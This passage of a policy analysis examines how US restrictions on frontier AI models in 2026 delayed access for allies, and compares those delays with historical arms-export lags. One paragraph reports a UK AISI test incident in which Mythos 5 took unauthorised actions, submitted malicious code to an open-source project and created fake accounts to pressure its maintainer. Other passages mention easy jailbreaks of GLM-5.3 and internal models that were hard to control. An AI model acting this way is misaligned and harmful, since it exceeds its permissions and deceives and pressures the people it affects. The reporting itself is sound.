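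The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as covered. It can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. For example, a developer might give the government a model on 1 March, trusted partners on 31 March and the public on 30 April. A German company that is not a partner would get the model 60 days after the US government and 30 days after the first American companies, but on the same day as most American businesses. The order doesn't limit the time between the partner and public releases. The government's 30 days may add little delay, because the developer can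 finish its own tests while officials do theirs. But industry representatives had objected to a longer review, saying it would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

The order does not mention allies. It tells agencies to help American hospitals, banks and utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, and describes the effort as "America First". But it doesn't require trusted partners to be American. It also gives agencies no authority to require developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

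### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI was planning to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June when the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted to know that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

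The limited preview began on 26 June. The partners were a handful of American companies and organisations, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

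The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this "de facto licensing" and argues that the June order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). But Axios' source said OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic shut off its models, so fear of a similar order can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation.

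### Who chooses the trusted partners

Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing itself, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that both programmes' member lists would now need the government's explicit approval. One of the two people said the White House would handle these approvals through Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for information about software flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

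A White House official denied that the government would "provide approvals for AI releases" and said that companies took part voluntarily. The denial doesn't really contradict CNBC's sources, who described approval of the partners, not of the release. CNBC's report is also plausible because Lutnick's department had already approved the American users of Mythos 5 in June.

David Sacks, who had defended the June order, objected to this direction. After the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that matched or beat the best public American models on at least one benchmark, he wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He thought the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

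### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration has still not published the framework, which the executive order required by 1 August. The order did not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and the threshold depends on classified tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell in advance whether a particular model will go through the process.

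In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed other things outsiders did not know, including who had access to the framework and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's analysis, so the two are not independent. American companies were struggling too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted partner status as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

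Some foreign organisations have qualified. Anthropic admitted several to Project Glasswing before the government became involved in the lists, and the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 afterwards, so Washington does not permanently exclude all foreigners. But no public document gives the criteria, so a Polish power company can't know whether to improve its security, ask its government to lobby Washington or not bother. An ally that wants to buy an American missile can at least read the questions that officials will ask about the sale.

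Allies may also learn less from American testing than they used to. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government put the order into effect. If the pause lasts, allied governments that have to wait for the Americans to finish testing won't see the results unless the Americans share them privately.

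### Britain loses its early look

American companies voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release, so a request from the White House was enough to interrupt the arrangement.

Early access is valuable because developers can change a model's safeguards before launch. Testers can still find faults after a release, but by then people are using the model. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, and internal security information. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the researchers looked for ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

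On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organisations. It had not first given Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to reach more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible".

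The Financial Times reported that the decision worried officials in London, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Publicly, Britain's Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

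Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) interpreted the request as covering these three models. If so, the British testers could use the public versions like any other customer, but they had missed the chance to test the models before release and may also have lacked access to special versions with fewer safeguards.

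### The reasons on each side

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

The first reason makes some sense for a model that is good at hacking, because each additional organisation with early access could leak the model or its findings while American systems still have unrepaired flaws. But the British institute is a government body with long experience of such models, and its tests help find weaknesses in safeguards that protect Americans too. The argument is also weaker for Mythos 5.1 after 1 September, because by then a number of American organisations were already using it and could have leaked it themselves.

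The official's claim about a consistent policy is harder to assess. The institute had tested Mythos 5, even though the US government had restricted that model to American organisations. It also tested GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI, its developer, rated as "critical", in the week of the model's release in early September. Both tests would fit a policy of giving Americans access first and Britain second if American agencies had already finished with those models, but not a policy of keeping such models from Britain altogether. Neither test explains why Mythos 5.1 was different.

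One possible answer is an accident in July during the institute's hacking tests. The institute had deliberately connected AI agents to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody came to harm.

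Anthropic then paused some hacking tests by outside organisations and tightened its controls. Neither Anthropic nor the American official gave this as the reason for delaying British testing of the next model, though it would have been a respectable one. In its announcement, Anthropic pointed to the US government's role in widening access.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request. Politico reported only that the company appeared to have agreed so far. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House prompted Anthropic's decision by telling companies in September to stop sharing. Anthropic released the model on 1 September, so for the request to have prompted the decision, officials would have had to make it by that day. They may well have asked informally, but Anthropic declined to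 comment to Politico.

### The request withdrawn

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed itself and that American developers could again give the institute models before release. It credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, whose government had failed to get an exemption from the June order. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the evidence for the reversal is mainly the Telegraph's report.

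If the report is right, the request ended within 17 days of becoming public. Britain probably succeeded this time because it asked for much less. In June an exemption would have covered millions of British users, whereas in October the White House only had to let a few government testers see models they had seen before. American companies also had reason to want the institute's help, since its findings had improved their safeguards.

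The reversal did not give Britain a right to early access. Two days later, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments as an open question. The British and American governments also disagree about regulation in general. According to Butcher, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants common international safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

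### Who waited, and how long

These delays affected different people, and only some of them amount to treating foreigners worse.

| Model | Who had it first | Who waited | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Mainly American partners, from 7 April | Foreign organisations in the second group of partners | 8 weeks |
| Public model of the same class (Fable 5) | Mythos Preview partners, from 7 April | The general public everywhere | 9 weeks |
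| GPT-5.6 | A few approved American organisations, from 26 June | Everyone else, including most Americans | 12 days until approval |
| Mythos 5.1 | Selected American organisations, from 1 September | Foreign organisations and most Americans | Anthropic gave no end date |
| Mythos 5.1, for testing | American organisations | Britain's AI Security Institute | 40 days until the reported reversal |

Anthropic chose to wait nine weeks before releasing Fable 5 because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Users in the United States waited just as long as users in France. This kind of delay may have drawbacks, but it isn't evidence that the United States withholds AI from allies.

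GPT-5.6 is a mixed case because the few companies with early access were all American, but most American companies waited as long as the rest of the world. A British bank that competes with one of those companies was behind for about two weeks, and so was an American bank without early access.

Mythos 5.1 is the clearest case of foreigners being worse off. Most Americans could not use it either, but an American hospital or security company could hope to join the approved group, while a foreign one had to wait for Anthropic and the US government to agree on international access. The gap was narrow for ordinary users, because Fable 5.1 went on general sale on the day of the announcement, and the technology site tbreak listed the usual paid plans for it. Foreigners lacked access to the work that the public model's safeguards block, mainly sensitive work on cybersecurity and biology.

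Even if the institute received Mythos 5.1 on the day of the reversal, it was too late to help change the model's safeguards before launch. The 40 days in the table's last row understate this loss.

### A wait before building the next model

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed another kind of delay in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A developer that finished a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei wanted legislation that would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would write rules to suit themselves.

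The developer's own researchers would be the first to wait. If they finished a model on 1 January 2027, they could not use it to build its successor until sometime between 2 March and 1 April. The company could still sell the model during those weeks, at home or abroad. Both American and foreign customers would get the successor later than they otherwise would.

The proposal might reduce one advantage developers have over everyone else. A company can now use a new model to speed up its own research for months before outsiders see it. If the company had to wait before doing so, a customer in Tokyo might be using the model before its maker could use it to build a better one. That would happen only if the company released the model during the wait, which Amodei's 60 to 90 days would not require.

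### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Some of the strongest models may never reach customers. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

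OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A model that its makers struggle to control can cause trouble on the company's own computers and can still help build a stronger model.

Neither company has announced such a policy, and a debate among staff is weak evidence of what their managers will do. If a company did keep its best model internal, neither Americans nor foreigners could buy it, but the US government might still have access. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff. If that came to include unreleased models, allies would be roughly where Japan was with the F-22,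 except that there would be no export ban to repeal. Release dates would not reveal the lag either, because the model would never be released.

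## What excluded countries can use instead

On 16 June 2026, four days after Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of a new model, GLM-5.2, for anyone to download. The better such substitutes are, the less an ally loses when the United States withholds a frontier model. The same was true of the Chinese drones that Iraq bought. By December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability and somewhat further behind in hacking.

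### How far behind open-weight models are

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka counted the days between the release of a model's weights and the first day a public closed model had scored at least as well on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

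The figure therefore rises by one each day until a stronger open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. It also describes only the past, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2, which led the closed models with 368. Still, the gap has been fairly steady. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's estimates, gives an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

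Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer gap for cybersecurity, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain the calculation in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Counting from those months to October gives six to seven months. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, and Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

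*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from February. The higher one comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the attack as a model from the previous November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new, better defended networks. Mythos 5 had come out almost five months before Kimi's weights, so the gap had roughly held.

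Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 trails closed models depend heavily on the test. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an Artificial Analysis index and put it 3.4 months behind. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, found it similar to a closed model released six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). On a public set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview 99.5 percent, so the test barely distinguished them. But on a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1 percent.

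Developers may also train on published test questions, deliberately or not, which raises scores without making the model more useful. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. A company with unusual work will probably face a gap closer to the private figure.

| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Gap | Source |
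|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | General, one public index | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| GLM-5.2 | General, US government tests | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General, one public index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December | Raschka |

Raschka's method counts only public closed models, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. He puts Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind because the first public closed model to match it, Fable 5, was released on 9 June. But selected organisations had been using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, since 7 April. If Mythos Preview already matched Ergo then, Ergo was 240 days behind the models available to those organisations. The gap is longer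 still for models that developers use only internally, and outsiders can't measure it.

### What was on offer after the June shutdown

For most foreigners who lost access to Fable 5, the best replacement was another American model. The order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older models. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on all nine tests CAISI used to compare them, though only slightly higher in mathematics. A German company that moved to GLM-5.2 in June therefore gave up some quality for a model that nobody could switch off.

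Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model at the time, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. GLM-5.2 was cheaper to use, though. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with similar closed models.

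The substitutes were weakest at cyberattacks, the ability that had led Anthropic and Washington to restrict Mythos. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which followed in July, did not close the gap. British and American government testers examined it together in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in writing on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had closed the gap.

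By September, he looked closer to being right. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They also got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in making an open rival look dangerous, but Epoch's results point the same way. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. A French bank that could not get Mythos Preview in April could therefore download a broadly comparable model about five months later, as could the criminals it was worried about.

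Suppliers outside China and the United States also offered models. The Tokyo company Sakana AI had Fugu Ultra, and the city of Rio de Janeiro had its own. Neither was among the models that AISI picked in July as candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and neither was in CAISI's comparison with GLM-5.2, so those tests don't help buyers judge them. Buyers would also need to know what such a product is built on. Sakana is known for research on making existing models work together. A system that passes difficult questions to American models loses access to them when Washington cuts them off, even if its developer is Japanese.

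### Running a downloaded model

Owning the weights is of little use without the computers to run them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "3T-class", which means its weights are about 3 trillion numbers. If each takes half a byte, they fill 1.5 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company needs at least 19 of them just to hold one copy, and more to answer many users at once. A large bank can easily afford that, but a small clinic would have to rent the model from a provider, which could again cut it off.

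Serving a whole country takes far more computing power. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so, mostly on chips that American companies designed. Allies that use open-weight models therefore depend less on American model developers but still depend almost as much on American chips.

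Some allied governments will also hesitate to use a Chinese model in a power company or a ministry. Running it on their own servers keeps their data out of China, but doesn't rule out hidden behaviour that the developer trained into the model and testers may miss. CAISI reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2, but that only shows how well the model resists outsiders. Amazon's Ergo avoids the problem for now, but it means another three months' delay, and Washington could still restrict its successor.

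### Whether China will keep supplying

Chinese companies have practical reasons to publish their weights. Other firms can then run the models on their own computers, which spreads them much further than a developer short of chips could alone. But the decision may not stay with the companies. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

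On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

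The AI controls are part of a larger revision that also covers solar power and biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of 26 others. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the ban would apply to the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Few foreign customers could have bought these technologies anyway. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

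The draft would not control technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so people who have downloaded GLM-5.3 would not need Beijing's permission to keep using it. But a new model's weights are not public until the developer publishes them, and the draft simplifies licensing for open-source exports without fully exempting them. A developer whose new model contains restricted technology would therefore apparently need a licence for the first release, which officials could delay or refuse. They did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the public consultation was still open.

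The draft doesn't restrict hosted access, so Beijing could also end up allowing hosted access but withholding the weights, as in the American arrangement. An ally that had left an American provider to get the weights would then be no better off. After a ban on new releases, people would still have the models already published, but those would gradually become outdated. If nobody published a better open-weight model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka's gap of 93 days would grow to 458 days after a year.

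American policy could slow Chinese developers too. The November chip rule makes it harder for them to rent large amounts of computing power in Malaysia and other third countries, and they need that power to train new models and serve customers. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Blocking such accounts should slow anyone who relies on them, though nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress came from distillation. Rivals couldn't distill the strongest models at all if laboratories kept those models for internal use.

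*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed developers could gain another advantage by continually training their models on users' feedback. A developer that releases its weights sees much less of how people use the model. Lambert still expects open models to do well in repetitive business tasks, and thinks their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability.

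Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new tests. But if developers or officials in Beijing become more worried about misuse, the open-weight models available to foreign users could be good at other work but weak at the tasks for which Washington restricts American models.

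### Building a national model

Supporters of national AI programmes in Europe and Australia share Mark Carney's worry about relying too heavily on certain foreign models. A home-grown model would still work during a dispute between Washington and an American company. Its developers could train it on local law and languages, and the country would keep people who know how to build such systems. Supporters can also point to Britain, whose own atomic bomb programme helped it regain American cooperation in 1958.

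An AI model is out of date within months, whereas a bomb design stays useful for decades. Europe could spend nearly 18 years getting Galileo, its satellite navigation system, into service because the technology did not change much in the meantime. A government that pays for a national model has to keep paying for successors to compete with American companies that earn money from customers all over the world.

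The programmes so far are small by comparison. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model. An Australian start-up, Sovereign Australia AI, announced in 2025 that it had ordered 256 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Canada promised the Toronto developer Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power, in a data centre that an American company, CoreWeave, would run. The EU has larger plans, for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, but those chips would probably be American as well.

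Critics therefore say public money would do more good if spent on data centres and on engineers who can adapt existing open-weight models. That seems right for most countries, provided they download and test the weights before they need them. It gives a hospital or a tax office a fallback at a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model. But the country would not have the best tools for finding flaws in its software, and it would depend on others continuing to publish good weights. France has a stronger case than Australia for building its own models because it already has an established developer, Mistral.

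### Bargaining with machines, chips and money

Some allies control things that American AI companies need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture Nvidia's best chips. In theory, the Dutch or Taiwanese government could respond to losing access to a model by withholding machines or chips.

A threat to withhold chipmaking machines or chips would be hard to carry out. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply in June, whereas stopping new ASML machines would not switch off any American models and would reduce the supply of chips only much later. ASML would lose revenue at once. It also makes the light source for these machines in San Diego, which has helped Washington press the Netherlands to refuse them to China. Taiwan's position is weaker still, because it relies on the United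 States for weapons and possibly for its survival. These suppliers are better placed to seek concessions in a negotiation than to retaliate after a cut-off.

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia successfully bargained for chips with money and energy, getting authorisations for large numbers of them after offering investment, land and electricity. Investment did not protect Gulf states' access to models. Funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi had invested in Anthropic, but the June order applied to Qataris and Emiratis as it did to all other foreigners.

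Pax Silica, the American-led agreement on AI supply chains, also does not guarantee allies a model, and its declaration is not binding. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners that included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia, and the Emirates and Qatar joined the next month. The members promised to cooperate on minerals, chip manufacturing, energy and data centres. Six months later, Washington cut off the citizens of all the partner countries.

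In 1948, Britain supplied uranium ore in return for nuclear information in named areas. In a similar bargain over AI, a country might offer chip-making machines or electricity in return for a fixed period of notice before any cut-off, or for continued access for its hospitals and power companies. Britain could also offer AISI's help with testing safeguards, which would cost it much less.

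## Why some lags lasted years and others weeks

Waits for withheld technology have ranged from less than two weeks to more than half a century. The table compares the main cases. For most weapons, the wait shown is the export lag up to the first delivery. For refusals and withdrawals, it is the time until the supplier relented.

| What | From whom | Form | Length | Mechanism | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
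| Nuclear weapon designs | Britain | Refusal | 12 years | Act of Congress | British bombs and Sputnik, then a new act |
| Naval nuclear propulsion | Allies except Britain | Refusal | 67 years | Act of Congress and government policy | AUKUS, for Australia only |
| F-15 | Israel | Delay | 15 months | Case-by-case approval | Delivery of aircraft already in American service |
| F-16 | Many friendly countries outside NATO | Export version offered instead | 18 months as general policy | Presidential policy | A new president |
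| Soviet-standard T-72 | Poland, Czechoslovakia | Export version | No full end | Soviet government decision | A later version narrowed the difference |
| F-22 | Every country, mainly Japan | Refusal | Permanent | Ban that Congress renewed yearly | Nothing; production stopped |
| F-35 | Turkey | Withdrawal | From July 2019 | Executive decision, then act of Congress | Condition: Turkey gives up its Russian missiles |
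| AMRAAM | Taiwan | Delay | 12 years | Policy on new weapons in a region | China's test of a similar missile |
| Tomahawk | Britain | Delay | 15 years | Government policy and late British demand | A sale after the Gulf War |
| Armed drones | United Arab Emirates | Unarmed export version | 7 years to an approval, later suspended | Missile control guidelines | Competition from China and Turkey |
| Strong encryption | Most foreign users | Export version | At least 4½ years | Export regulations | Mainly commercial competition |
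| Accurate civilian GPS | Civilians everywhere | Degraded signal | 10 years | Executive decision | Regional jamming, correction stations and commerce |
| AI chips in large numbers | About 120 countries | Limit on quantity | Never enforced | Commerce Department rule | A new administration |
| Mythos Preview | Foreign organisations | Delay | 8 weeks | Anthropic's choice | A second group of partners |
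| Fable 5 | All foreigners, and in practice Americans | Withdrawal | 18 days | Is-informed letter | A new safeguard and promises to Washington |
| Mythos 5 | The EU's cybersecurity agency | Delay | Over 2 months | Government approval and talks with Anthropic | Access for testing |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except a few American organisations | Delay | 12 days | White House request | Government approval |
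| Mythos 5.1, for testing | Britain's AI Security Institute | Refusal | 40 days | Anthropic's decision and a White House request | A reported reversal after British lobbying |

These cases are well known because someone objected to the wait, so they are not a random sample. Few people write about technology that is delivered on time. The table therefore makes long lags look more common than they are, and it can't show how often the United States withholds a technology.

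The oldest AI case dates from January 2025, so none could have lasted ten years yet. Some foreign organisations were still waiting for Mythos 5.1 with no date set, and their wait may be long.

### What the long lags have in common

The most useful comparison is between the F-22 and the F-35, both built by Lockheed Martin with stealth technology that the United States badly wants to keep secret. No foreign country ever got the F-22, but Britain received its first F-35 three years before the US Marine Corps had a squadron ready. Fear of leaks can't explain that difference by itself. The F-35's designers expected foreign buyers from the start, partner countries helped pay for its development, and Congress did not ban its export. The comparison isn't perfect, because the F-22 was the better air-combat fighter and Washington could offer the F-35 in its place.

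Fear of leaks best explains the nuclear cases, where spies had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. It doesn't explain the limits on GPS or on strong encryption, which foreigners already knew how to build. Iran got the F-14 after only 16 months, which shows that Washington sometimes accepted a serious risk of leaks for a customer it wanted.

Legislation probably makes refusals last longer. The Commerce Department could end its order against Anthropic in a day, whereas changing the McMahon Act needed a majority in both houses of Congress. However, Congress may pass such laws mainly when its members are very worried, in which case that worry would explain both the law and the long lag. Officials also kept AMRAAMs from Taiwan for years and degraded civilian GPS for a decade, though no law required them to. A decision that an official can reverse quickly may still last a long time if nobody has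 much reason to reverse it.

Rival suppliers helped end the restrictions on drones and encryption, but slowly. Iraq had Chinese armed drones in 2015, but Washington didn't reinterpret the missile guidelines until 2020. Rival suppliers don't explain the F-35, which the United States shared early even though no other Western country had a stealth fighter to sell.

A country that doesn't need export revenue can refuse more sales. *U.S. National Defense Acquisition and Budgetary Policy in an International Perspective* (DeVore and Jones, 2011) puts annual American spending on defence research and development at $79 billion, compared with $12 billion for all 27 EU members combined. American manufacturers also have a huge home market, while independent producers elsewhere need exports to stay in business. This helps explain why France offered the Emirates easier terms for the Rafale than the United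 States did for the F-35. It explains less about the differences between American cases. Congress renewed the F-22 export ban in 2009 even though the factory needed orders. The 40-bit limit on encryption in easily exported programs lasted for most of the 1990s, although American software companies made about half their sales abroad.

The F-22 was designed without exports in mind, which clearly lengthened the wait for it. But an export version that is easy to make can also delay access to the full product. Netscape could weaken its browser for foreigners at almost no cost, so Washington could let them have that version immediately while refusing them the full one for years.

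None of these explanations fits the fifteen-year lag for the British Tomahawk well. Britain was a trusted ally, no law singled it out, and the missile needed no expensive redesign. Britain was also late to want the missile, which probably explains part of the lag. In the F-22's case, all five factors were present, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Eighteen hand-picked cases are too few to separate factors that so often occur together.

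How long a lag seems also depends on how quickly the technology is replaced. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 84 days after Fable 5, so the 18-day cut-off took up about a fifth of Fable 5's time as the company's newest public model. Britain's fifteen-year wait for the Tomahawk took up about a third of the 43 years since that missile entered American service. Measured this way, the Tomahawk lag is still longer, but by much less than comparing fifteen years with 18 days suggests.

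### Statistics on the spread of military technology

Scholars have long believed that secrecy and the closed habits of the defence industry keep military inventions from spreading as widely as civilian ones. Schmid (2017) tested this in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, using 17,735 groups of related patents that 35 organisations, including Boeing, Raytheon and the US Navy, filed between 2006 and 2010. About 2,100 of the groups were for military technology. Most of the organisations also work on civilian products, which made the comparison between military and civilian patents fairer.

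Schmid measured each patent's spread by counting how often later patents cited it. The average was 2.3 citations, but 43 percent of the patents had none. He therefore compared military and civilian patents using negative binomial regression, which suits counts with many zeros and a few very high values. The comparison controlled for each patent's technical breadth, its year, the number of earlier patents it cited and the number of places where its owner had filed it.

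Military patents received about 3 percent fewer citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from about 11 percent fewer to 6 percent more. With American patents left out, military ones received about 10 percent fewer, which was still not statistically significant. Patents owned by government agencies spread no less than those owned by companies.

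Schmid doesn't deny that secrecy and export controls are barriers, but he suggests that military money makes up for them because it has often paid for technologies with many uses, such as computers and the internet.

But citations measure how inventors use published ideas, at home as well as abroad. Governments keep some inventions out of public patents, and a Polish engineer can cite an American radar patent even if Poland never receives the radar. The study is therefore weak evidence about how long an ally waits for a finished weapon.

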